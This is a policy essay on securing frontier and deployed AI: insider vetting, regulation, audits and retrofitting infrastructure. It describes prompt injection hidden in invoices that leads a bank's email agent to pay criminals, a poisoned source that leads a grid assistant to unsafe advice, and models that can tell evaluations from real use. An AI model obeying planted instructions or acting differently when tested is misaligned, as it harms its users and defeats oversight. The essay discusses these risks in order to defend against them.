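Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting. Most employees would go through basic checks. For the most sensitive jobs, the company would interview both the employees and their references. Only people in the top tier could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and even they would have to work in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues call this system the closest that private companies can realistically get to government clearances, and leave open whether it is enough for SL-5.

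Companies can pay for interviews, but only the government can search intelligence records. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the government could check researchers for links to foreign intelligence services without giving them a full clearance. This would be faster and less intrusive than a full clearance, which can involve a polygraph test and questions about mental health.

Vetting every employee would do a lot of harm for limited protection. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, two of whom are spies, and its vetting catches 80% of spies but wrongly rejects 5% of honest people. It would reject about 100 honest employees and still have a 36% chance of missing at least one spy. If only 40 people needed access to the weights, the developer could vet just those people and would wrongly reject about two. Some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce access to a few dozen people at most, while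 others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Better software can narrow the disagreement by letting many researchers use a model without being able to copy it.

Requiring US citizenship would be especially damaging. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had done their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. Excluding them would slow American research and might send some of them to rival developers abroad. The engineer arrested at OpenAI is a Saudi national who joined in 2025 (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). But one case is weak evidence about foreign employees in general, and Edward Snowden was an American with a top-secret clearance when he copied the NSA's files. Having employees work in pairs and limiting what anyone can copy protect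 against spies of any nationality.

### Public money and the defence acts

Developers underinvest in protection because much of the benefit goes to the public, and Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't fix this. Gekker and colleagues suggest grants, tax breaks and promises to buy from developers that reach a given security level. They also cite successful partnerships in other fields with contracts lasting more than twenty years. Long contracts would reassure developers that funding will survive an election, but they could leave taxpayers paying for outdated security. Splitting a contract into stages, with a review before each payment, would make mistakes easier to correct.

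Subsidies for SL-5 would mostly go to the largest developers, which have the models most worth stealing. A smaller competitor would get no help, and might later face rules designed for facilities it can't afford. The government could reduce the larger developers' advantage by funding research on secure chips that any company can buy, and by renting space at secure sites to any developer whose model is dangerous enough to need it.

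Congress has begun with the military's own systems. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, passed in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to create a security framework for its AI that weighs costs against benefits (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). According to Apollo Research (2025), the framework must cover insider threats, and another section of the act requires a policy on tampering and prompt injection. Ferraro, in *CMMC for AI*, calls the framework an important first and says it covers the physical security and cybersecurity of AI that the Pentagon buys.

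These rules could give developers a reason to improve their security, but they may protect only what the Pentagon uses. A developer might guard the military's copy of a model well and leave the original less secure. GovWin's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* notes that a draft of the act also proposed a public-private partnership to protect highly capable AI systems. That would address the broader problem more directly.

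### What secrecy costs

Strong protection slows research. At the highest levels of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Two teams in separate compartments might spend months on the same problem without knowing it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that their limits on moving data might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

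Secrecy also makes outside scrutiny harder. Independent researchers can test a model over the internet today, but if it were kept at an isolated site, they would have to pass vetting and travel there. A company could use security rules to silence an employee who wanted to report a dangerous model. If the government helps pay for a secure site, it could require the developer to admit independent testers, and it could protect employees who report safety problems to officials.

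These costs are easier to justify for a few very capable models than for a whole company. A developer can keep publishing research on older or smaller models, and can lower a model's protection once its abilities become common.

### Copying a model without stealing it

A rival can also use distillation to copy much of what a model can do, which means asking the model many questions and training another model on the answers. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed how well this can work by training a model about a twentieth the size of its own R1 model on roughly 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The smaller model solved 73% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 80% for R1. Another model of the same size, which DeepSeek trained by trial and error without R1's answers, solved 47%.

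DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning to train on, whereas many closed models show customers only a summary or the final answer. This makes it harder for a rival to copy a closed model by training on its outputs, but isolating the weights does not prevent this kind of copying. RAND's SL-3 measures include limiting how many questions each account can ask, though a determined rival can get around this by opening many accounts. Stricter limits would also affect honest customers.

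Rivals may also catch up through their own research. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability, so stolen weights can lose much of their value within a year. Security is still useful because a developer that releases a stronger model every six months always has a new one to protect, and the same secure building can protect each of them. Delaying rivals by even a few months also gives defenders important time to finish patching.

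Distillation weakens the case for protecting released models much more than the case for protecting unreleased ones, because it requires access to a model's answers. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to get a growing share of a model's value from using it for their own research, which would also mean they give up less by keeping it off the internet. A developer with a limited budget should therefore secure its unreleased models first. For a model it already sells to millions of people, detecting accounts that are copying its answers may be more useful than adding another layer of defence around the weights.

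## Writing security requirements and checking that they are met

No law requires a developer to reach any of RAND's Security Levels, and most of the other protections described so far are voluntary too. A government that wants to make some of them compulsory has to write requirements that an outsider can check and pay someone to check them. Comiter drew up an early plan for this in 2019.

### Comiter's compliance programme

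The programme covers an AI system from the first plans to the aftermath of an attack. An organisation begins by testing whether AI suits the job and asking how an opponent could have tampered with the data it plans to use. While building the system, it encrypts the data and the model, limits who can share them, and watches for people preparing an attack. Such people can be hard to spot, because someone who sends a content filter the same image a hundred times may be a developer testing new software or an attacker looking for a version that gets through.

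The organisation also has to plan how it will respond to an attack. For example, police officers would learn that graffiti on a stop sign may be an attack on driverless cars. They would have to respond immediately, because the cars would keep driving through the junction.

Comiter wanted the programme to be compulsory for the government's own AI and for companies that sell AI to the government. Agencies could apply for a waiver if a successful attack would have no effect. Other companies would have to comply only if an attack on their systems could seriously harm the public. Existing regulators would adapt the requirements to their industries, so a maker of driverless cars would probably deal with the transport department.

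He accepted that no company could prevent every attack, and asked only for reasonable efforts. A company that had tested AI's suitability in good faith could expect more lenient treatment if an attack succeeded. This is fair, since many of these flaws have no patch. But it also gives companies a reason to decide to use AI first and write the test afterwards. A regulator could discourage that by asking to see projects that the company had rejected or restricted because of a test.

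In 2023, Dempsey and other experts hesitated to recommend a sweeping AI security law because they couldn't tell how it would differ from existing cybersecurity law. They wanted agencies to explain how their current rules apply to AI, as some had already done for bias and discrimination. This approach works well for banks, whose supervisors can already ask about their software, but less well for frontier developers, which have no such supervisor.

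### How much a bank's email agent should do alone

Comiter's suitability test asks about the value of the AI system, how easy it is to attack, the damage an attack would do, the cost of not using AI, and the alternatives. The answer can be anything from full autonomy to no AI at all. Suppose a bank wants an agent to read emails from business customers and start the payments they ask for. (The bank's costs and losses are invented.)

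**Value.** Staff time spent reading these emails and entering the payments costs $4 million a year. If the agent entered the payments and staff only checked its work, the checking would cost $1 million a year.

An attacker only has to send an email, or hide instructions in an invoice that a real customer forwards. Even the best models sometimes follow planted instructions. Suppose attackers still fool the agent ten times a year, despite the protections the bank would add.

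**Damage.** If the agent can pay anyone any amount, each successful attack might cost $500,000, for a total of $5 million a year. Other banks that rent the same model might fall for the same email.

**Cost of not using AI.** The bank would keep paying the $4 million already counted under the question about value. Comiter lists the two questions separately, but a bank that added the answers together would count the same money twice. This question is still a useful reminder that people make mistakes too. If staff miss one fraudulent request in ten, the bank already loses $500,000 a year.

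Customers can instead log in to the bank's app and enter payments themselves. This is less convenient when the invoice arrives by email, but confirming a payment in the app is much safer than confirming it in the email conversation.

The bank can now compare four settings. The table assumes that 80% of payments are for $2,000 or less and go to a supplier the customer has paid before.

| Setting | Staff costs saved | Expected fraud | Net result |
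|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | $0 | $0.5 million | –$0.5 million |
| The agent drafts payments and staff check them all | $3.0 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| The agent pays known suppliers up to $2,000 and staff check the rest | $3.8 million | $0.5 million | $3.3 million |
| The agent pays anyone any amount | $4.0 million | $5.0 million | –$1.0 million |

The bank should let the agent make only small payments to known suppliers. Attackers would have to succeed 400 times a year before these unchecked payments cost more than the staff time they save. Full autonomy would be better only if attackers succeeded less than about once every two years. The bank can only guess how often attackers will succeed, but its decision is the same for any rate between these two.

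The payment software has to enforce the limits, because an attacker who can fool the agent can also get it to ignore its instructions. The agent must not be able to add a supplier or raise its own cap. The software should treat a changed account number as a new supplier, since pretending that a supplier has switched banks is a common fraud. It also needs a daily limit, or an attacker could split $500,000 into 250 payments. Customers would use the app to confirm anything outside these limits.

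### Which rules already exist

The EU's AI Act would probably not require the bank to do any of this. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to resist input attacks, poisoning and attempts to extract confidential data, but the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and not making payments. Separate EU rules on banks' digital resilience do apply to the agent, as they do to the bank's other technology. Under Comiter's test, the agent would face stricter controls because of the damage it could do, whatever its category.

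The EU has also postponed Article 15. It was due to apply from August 2026 to the listed uses and from August 2027 to AI inside regulated products such as machinery. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A major reason for the delay was that companies didn't yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. The EU had set a deadline before anyone knew exactly what companies would have to build, which is one of the main dangers of legislating early.

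Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models and has applied since August 2025. Their developers must test them against attacks, report serious incidents, and provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and the buildings and hardware that house it. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can show that they comply. Those who sign it set a goal of protecting against at least outside criminals and disloyal insiders, much like RAND's SL-3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused but still has to obey Article 55.

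| Rule or guidance | Who has to comply | Main security duties | Timing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Resist manipulation, poisoning and data extraction | December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Test models, protect them and report serious incidents | Since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue |
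| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of most products with digital components | Build in security, supply updates and report exploited flaws | Reporting since September 2026, most other duties from December 2027 | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report the worst incidents | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
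| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| UK code of practice and ETSI standard | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | 13 principles, from design to disposal | Code published January 2025 | None |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Apply NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI | Preliminary draft published December 2025 | None |
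| Five Eyes guidance on AI agents | Nobody | Use agents only for low-risk tasks | Published May 2026 | None |

The EU's fines are larger than California's. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, an EU fine of 3% would be $300 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. Violating California's law could still hurt a company's reputation, but the state's fine alone won't persuade a large developer to spend $30 million on security.

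SB 53 has two other weaknesses as a security law. First, large developers must explain how they protect unreleased model weights, but each developer sets its own standard and breaks the law mainly by failing to follow it. A vague promise is therefore legally safer than a demanding one. Second, a developer must report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, so the state might never learn that a foreign intelligence service had copied a model.

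The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty is much more demanding. A manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, even if no one has been hurt. This would cover an ordinary flaw in an AI product's software, but it less clearly covers prompt injection, because the manufacturer already knew about that weakness.

The voluntary documents can still affect what companies do. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, can't fine anyone, but a government department could require suppliers to follow its profile. A court might also ask why a company ignored well-known advice. The Five Eyes guidance is stricter than the result of the bank's suitability test. A bank that followed the guidance closely would probably not let an agent send any payments. Compared with the limited setting, that would cost our imaginary bank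 $800,000 a year, which is a lot to pay to avoid frauds of at most $2,000 each.

### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for much more than any of these laws require. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he argued President Trump's executive order should make testing compulsory for risks such as hacking and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) included protecting model weights among the possible duties of frontier developers. Quartz (2026) reported that fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. This would correct the main weakness in California's penalties.

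In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for legislation published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, limits on how quickly AI can improve itself, and a way to hold back models whose safeguards haven't kept up. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an issue of his technology newsletter, explains that companies would have to assess even models used only by their own staff, because thieves can steal those too. Government agencies or testers they license would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. The government could then block a release or even a training run.

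Parekh considers this close to a licence to train and the most far-reaching idea in the essay. It has a security benefit, because weights that don't exist can't be stolen. But officials would have to predict a model's capabilities before it existed, using smaller trial runs and the previous model's results. They could more easily judge whether the developer's buildings and computers were secure enough to hold it. A law could therefore start by making adequate security a condition of training, and add capability predictions when the tests improve.

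Amodei also wants the government to follow a defined process, so that officials can't block models through arbitrary or secret decisions. Anthropic had seen the need for this in June, when the government suspended Fable 5 without giving the company a specific explanation.

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the outline voluntarily. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. The newspaper attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. If so, it is good evidence for his view that only a law can make everyone comply. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and says this helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The delay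 was evidently useful, though how useful depends on how serious the issues were.

### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets a regulator to serve its interests instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established companies often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. David Sacks, who advises Trump, accuses Amodei of this. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the proposals impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single family of models. He thinks the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) adds a financial motive, arguing that Anthropic needs to keep its place in an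 effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast.

Sacks is right that fixed costs burden small companies most, but legislators can exempt those companies, as California did by applying most duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Amodei's outline is also about frontier models, and most custom AI models that businesses use are far from the frontier.

VandeHei and Allen report safety advocates' reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. They are right, so exempting small models could miss some dangerous ones, but covering them all would impose the costs that Sacks describes. One solution is to give every new model a cheap automated test and require the full assessment only for those that score highly. The government could pay for the test, so that a startup with a harmless model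 would spend almost nothing.

Some of Amodei's other positions don't fit the capture theory very well. Parekh reports that Amodei wants a federal law to set minimum requirements and let states go further, and that he opposes protecting companies from lawsuits just because they complied. A company that mainly wanted shelter from competition would more likely ask for one lenient national rule and legal immunity. But even a sincere company can propose rules that suit it, since it knows its own methods best and tends to think they are right.

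Other critics share Sacks's worry about capture but reach the opposite conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Their concern is easier to act on than an argument about motives, because officials could publish every draft, consult small developers and outside researchers, and bar evaluators from taking jobs at companies they recently examined.

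The government also needs enough staff to avoid depending on the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but give it no power to block their release. The framework would also let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. Suppose CAISI has three teams that each need six weeks per model, and developers may release after eight weeks. If four models arrive together, the fourth has to wait six weeks for a free team. Its evaluation ends in week 12, four weeks after the developer could have released it.

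The framework relied on private assessors, who would have to build a new industry. The institute suggested that government teams might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. This seems right for frontier models, but thousands of businesses with ordinary AI agents would still need private auditors.

### Britain and international principles

According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. Andy Burnham wants other countries to accept that people must always keep control of AI, a principle set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to promote a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK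 PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reports and independent safety checks, and that the government also plans new domestic cybersecurity legislation.

Burnham announced this to a committee of MPs on 30 November. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which the prime minister quotes a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. In it, the institute warned that companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development.

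There are good reasons to start internationally. The leading developers are American and Chinese, and a company that disliked a British rule could release its model elsewhere first. A shared definition of a serious incident would also save companies from filing a different report in every country. But the G20 includes governments with very different views. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Burnham called for "a single set of global principles and standards" at the United Nations in September, a few hours after Trump told the same meeting he would resist attempts to rein in AI. Any principles both men accept may be too general for an inspector to use.

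The domestic route can be slow too. ETSI, the European standards body, turned Britain's voluntary code on connected devices into a technical standard, and Britain's law took effect five and a half years after the code. The AI code of practice, published in January 2025, has already led to an ETSI standard. If Parliament took as long again, a law based on the code would take effect in mid-2030.

The government could shorten this by requiring incident reports now and leaving detailed safeguards until later. Frontier developers already have to send such reports to the EU and California, so the extra work would be small. Britain could adopt international definitions once other countries agree on them.

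### Procurement and liability

A government can set conditions for its own purchases without a new AI law. Brookings' *How to improve cybersecurity for artificial intelligence* suggested around 2020 that governments require security certificates for the AI they buy, which would also create a market for auditors. Comiter would go further and let the Justice Department make compliance a condition of grants to local police. This would help small police forces, which he worries can't negotiate with large suppliers. Agencies can also update the conditions each time they sign a contract, which is much easier than amending a law. But an agency that badly wants a product may waive its own rules.

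Liability reaches companies that never sell to the government. The Brookings paper proposed that developers pay for harm from poisoning or input attacks if they hadn't met baseline standards, such as passing an audit. Developers that had met them would have a safe harbour, meaning full or partial protection from lawsuits. Ohio has had a similar law for ordinary data breaches since 2018, which lets a business defend itself in court by showing that it reasonably followed a recognised cybersecurity framework.

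How much protection a safe harbour gives matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good practice costs a supplier of AI agents $2 million a year and reduces the harm to other people from $4 million to $1 million. A supplier liable for all the harm adopts good practice, because doing so cuts its total cost from $4 million to $3 million. With a full safe harbour, it pays only the $2 million for good practice, and victims bear the remaining $1 million of harm.

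Suppose someone invents another safeguard, which costs $300,000 and halves the remaining harm. A supplier without a safe harbour buys it to save $500,000 in damages. A supplier with full protection saves nothing by buying it, so its security stays at the level of the official standard. If the safe harbour reduces damages by only 30%, the supplier still saves $350,000 and buys the safeguard. A partial safe harbour is therefore better in a field where standards quickly go out of date.

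American banks already work under something similar. When a criminal sends a payment order in a business customer's name, the bank can generally make the customer bear the loss if the bank used a "commercially reasonable" security procedure and followed it in good faith. In 2009 thieves took about $589,000 from the account of Patco, a construction company in Maine. The bank's software had flagged the payments as risky, but nobody acted on the warnings. In 2012 an appeals court decided that the bank's procedures weren't commercially reasonable. In 2014 another appeals court sided with a bank whose customer, Choice Escrow, had lost $440,000 after declining an option that required two people to approve each payment.

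These courts looked at how the bank and its customer had behaved, which is harder to fake than a certificate. Legislators could write a similar rule for AI agents. A bank that had capped its agent's payments and required confirmation in the app would have a good defence, and a customer who had turned off the confirmation would have a weak claim.

New EU rules will extend product liability to software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and a product can count as defective because the manufacturer failed to provide security updates. But only private individuals can claim compensation, for injury, damaged property or lost data, so the rules won't help a company whose AI agent has paid a criminal.

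### How companies get around checks

Self-assessment is the cheapest way to check compliance, because the company does the checking itself. The US Justice Department described a case where this failed in March 2025. MORSECORP, a defence contractor, had told the Pentagon in 2021 that it scored 104 on a cybersecurity scale running from –203 to 110. A consultant it hired later put the score at –142, but the company didn't correct its report until after investigators sent it a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million to settle the case, which a whistleblower had started. The Pentagon is now phasing in outside certification for many contractors. Self-assessment is still reasonable for low-risk systems if companies face large penalties for lying and employees can safely report it.

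Outside auditors should be more reliable, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particle pollution, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report a polluting plant as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution.

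This is some of the best evidence on how to organise AI audits. Under the White House Accord, developers choose their own auditors, which resembles the system that failed in Gujarat. Random assignment would be harder for AI because few firms are qualified, but developers could at least pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the auditors. Auditors also need agreed methods. Gekker and colleagues found that experts ranked protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies seventh in importance among possible projects. A developer's security is much harder to measure than chimney smoke, and smoke audits went badly wrong when the auditors weren't independent.

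Government inspectors don't depend on the company for their pay, but companies can prepare for inspections. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly until it ended. An AI developer could do something similar without intending to, because language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) showed this for several frontier models. Inspectors should therefore look at records from real use as well as test results.

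Amodei's plan for evaluators inside companies would make inspections harder to stage. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares it to bank supervision, in which examiners work on site. But access alone doesn't ensure that problems get fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had seen many of the problems but hadn't acted forcefully enough. Evaluators at an AI company would need a deadline for each repair and someone with the power to stop work if the company missed it.

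Incident reports are useful because they describe what happened outside a test. A company can avoid filing them by interpreting the definition of an incident narrowly, or by keeping so few records that it never discovers one. It can also hide incidents it knows about. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers, and the company paid them $100,000 through its programme for rewarding people who report flaws. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

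Regulators can discourage companies from hiding incidents by punishing silence much more severely than the incident itself. They can also compare reports from different companies. If a bank reports that an AI agent sent money to a criminal and the agent's supplier reports nothing, the regulator knows to contact the supplier. The comparison works only if the law requires both companies to keep records of the agent's actions.

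### Openness for fairness, secrecy for security

Security rules can also make fairness checks harder, because attackers can use the same published data and models that outside researchers rely on. Comiter gave the example of software that helps courts decide who gets bail. The public needs to know whether it is biased, but some defendants would benefit from knowing how to fool it.

The Brookings paper explains that making a model more resistant to manipulation can also make it reveal more about the people in its training data. A hospital that hardened a diagnostic model against input attacks might therefore make its patients' records easier to infer, and the usual privacy protections can weaken the model's defences again. A rule that demanded the greatest possible resistance to manipulation could conflict with the hospital's duty to protect its patients' privacy.

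Some fairness checks can be done without access to the model. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will commit new crimes. It obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in a Florida county and checked who was charged again within two years. Among those who weren't, the tool had labelled 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company that made COMPAS disputed this way of measuring fairness, but both sides could argue from the same data without the company having to publish its software.

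The bank could apply the same idea to its email agent. It could publish how often the agent delays payments for different groups of customers, while keeping secret the signs it treats as suspicious. An auditor chosen by the regulator could examine those signs privately, in case one of them is a foreign-sounding name.

New York City uses a similar arrangement for software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, employers who use such software have had to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary of it, but they don't have to publish the software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers decide whether the law covers their software, so outsiders couldn't tell how many of the other 373 had broken the law. A security law would have the same problem if it let a bank decide whether its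 own payment agent was high-risk.

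## Securing AI systems that are already in use

New rules often exempt systems already in use. For example, the EU AI Act's security duties for high-risk uses mostly won't cover a system that was on the market before the duties apply, unless its design changes significantly. A hospital or water company that already runs vulnerable AI has to work out for itself how to secure it, usually without interrupting service.

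### How far dependence has gone

Surveys of AI adoption often count pilot projects together with systems that people rely on. The difference becomes obvious when someone switches the tool off. The work continues if staff have been doing it alongside the tool, but stops if the organisation has moved them to other jobs.

Some of the best figures for 2026 on British finance come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) puts AI adoption at 86%, up from 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents but only 2% gave them much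 autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. The sample was small, with about 100 firms completing the whole questionnaire.

People still make most of the decisions at these firms, so many could probably manage without their agents, though more slowly. Their dependence on suppliers is more worrying. Outside companies provide 53% of the AI systems firms consider most important, and three companies account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships firms reported. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about security. In July 2024, a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at banks, airlines and hospitals. A bad update to a widely used AI model could cause similar disruption.

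In 2024, the latest year with federal figures, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records, up from 66% the year before, according to ASTP (2025), the federal health technology office. They used it, for example, to estimate a patient's risk of an illness or a return to hospital. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% had generative AI in their records system and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. A more recent American Medical Association survey, cited by IntuitionLabs, puts AI use among physicians at 81% by early 2026, but that figure includes physicians who were only aware of AI.

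Doctors can treat patients without a risk score, so losing the software that produces it would be inconvenient at most hospitals, but dangerous at a hospital that had cut back nurses' own checks because it relied on the software to monitor patients. Healthcare Dive reports that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI had checked its accuracy and 79% monitored it after installation, though fewer did so for all or most of their models. Such checks can detect a loss of accuracy, but they could easily miss a backdoor that affects only a few patients.

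Adoption figures for power and water companies are harder to find. Pendleton and colleagues warn about rapid adoption, but a regulator can't tell from that warning how many utilities would struggle without AI.

### The case for limited, reversible authority

In August 2026, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, published *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how frontier AI affects the security of critical infrastructure. They screened 250 sources, mainly from 2015 to January 2026, and kept 226. They sorted these by five subjects: new abilities for attackers and defenders, ways into a system, the spread of failures between systems, control over what happens, and organisations' ability to respond.

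Of these sources, some of which covered several subjects, 157 dealt with new abilities for attackers and defenders, but only 35 with response and 23 with the spread of failures. Thapa and colleagues caution that these counts measure research, not how often incidents happen. Even so, an operator whose AI has just failed will find much less research on what to do next than on how the attack worked.

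In one scenario, a power transmission company uses an AI assistant that reads engineering manuals, maintenance tickets and supplier notices. An attacker alters one of those sources, and during an emergency the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. The operator is tired and short of time, and the advice looks like normal procedure, so they follow it. Other software then reuses the same false information, which makes the problem harder to contain.

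Thapa and colleagues argue that AI should have limited and reversible authority wherever a mistake could be dangerous or permanent. For example, the AI might be able to read data but not change it, or a person might have to approve each action. Software that gives advice should be separate from software that operates equipment, and staff should be able to restore an earlier version quickly.

The review bases this argument on how failures happen and doesn't measure how much harm such limits prevent. But the argument fits the experiments on prompt injection, in which restrictions outside the model held up better than filters or training. Such limits also suit operators, because many defences in the research literature assume that someone can inspect the model, retrain it or test it offline, whereas a power company may rent a closed model and can't stop the grid for a test.

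Whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself as well as the software. An operator can reclose a circuit breaker in seconds, but can't take back badly treated water that people have already drunk.

### Retrofitting a water company

Suppose a water company wants to secure the AI it already uses. It starts by listing each tool, with the model and version behind it, the supplier, the data it reads, what it can change, and how staff would do the job without it. If the company notices a plainly dangerous permission along the way, it should remove that permission immediately, without waiting to finish the list.

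A company that lists its AI tools from purchasing records will miss some, because suppliers add AI to software it already has and employees use public chatbots without telling anyone. Thapa and colleagues recommend giving employees an approved alternative. Threatening to punish them for using public chatbots would probably make the list less accurate.

The company finds 40 AI tools. When it sorts them by model, it discovers that 26, from several suppliers, use the same one. It also has to map shared data, because five of the other 14 tools read maintenance records that those 26 write. A flaw in the shared model could therefore affect 31 of the 40 tools. Replacing the model wouldn't remove false entries already in the records.

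Some connections won't appear on either map. The Chinese report on the British survey also describes a Wharton School simulation in which AI trading programs came to manipulate prices without communicating, by reacting to one another.

Next, the company ranks the tools by the harm they could do, using questions like those in Comiter's suitability test. Of the 26 tools on the shared model, 12 only write text for staff, and an attack through one of them would do about $10,000 of damage. Eight can change customer accounts or place orders, and an attack through one of those would do $200,000 of damage. Six can adjust pumps and valves, and the figure for each is $2 million. An attacker who used the flaw against all 26 would cause $13.7 million of damage, 87% of it through the six tools that control equipment. If the company had ranked the tools by number of users, it would probably have started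 with the text tools.

The company cuts the tools' permissions before it tries to fix the model, because this is quick and also helps against undiscovered flaws. It lets the six equipment tools recommend changes but not make them. It also limits what the eight account and order tools can do, which reduces the possible loss from each tool from $200,000 to $25,000.

A person now has to approve every change to a pump or valve. If operators approve one bad recommendation in 20, the expected loss from the six equipment tools falls from $12 million to $600,000. But people tend to trust software that is usually right, and if they approved half the bad recommendations, the expected loss would be $6 million. The control system should therefore reject dangerous settings even when a person has approved them.

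Monitoring an AI tool helps only if someone can act on the alarm. Suppose the monitoring software takes one minute to notice an attack, staff take 20 minutes to reach a manager authorized to switch the tool off, and switching it off takes another ten. Letting the operator on duty switch it off would save almost 20 of those 31 minutes, while detecting the attack instantly would save only one.

The company could also move half of each group of tools to a model from a second supplier. The table compares the choices.

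| Arrangement | Tools directly exposed to one flaw | Exposed tools that can act without approval | Expected loss if attackers use it against all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 26 | 14 | $13.7 million |
| Limited permissions | 26 | 8 | $0.9 million |
| Second supplier | 13 | 7 | $6.9 million |
| Both | 13 | 4 | $0.5 million |

The second supplier helps less than the table suggests, because the company now has two models that could fail. If each has a 10% chance per year of a serious attack, the expected annual loss is about $1.4 million with one model or two. With two, the chance of at least one attack rises from 10% to 19%, while the chance of losing all 26 tools in the same year falls from 10% to 1%. The 1% figure is correct only if the attacks are unrelated, and an attack that fools one model often fools another.

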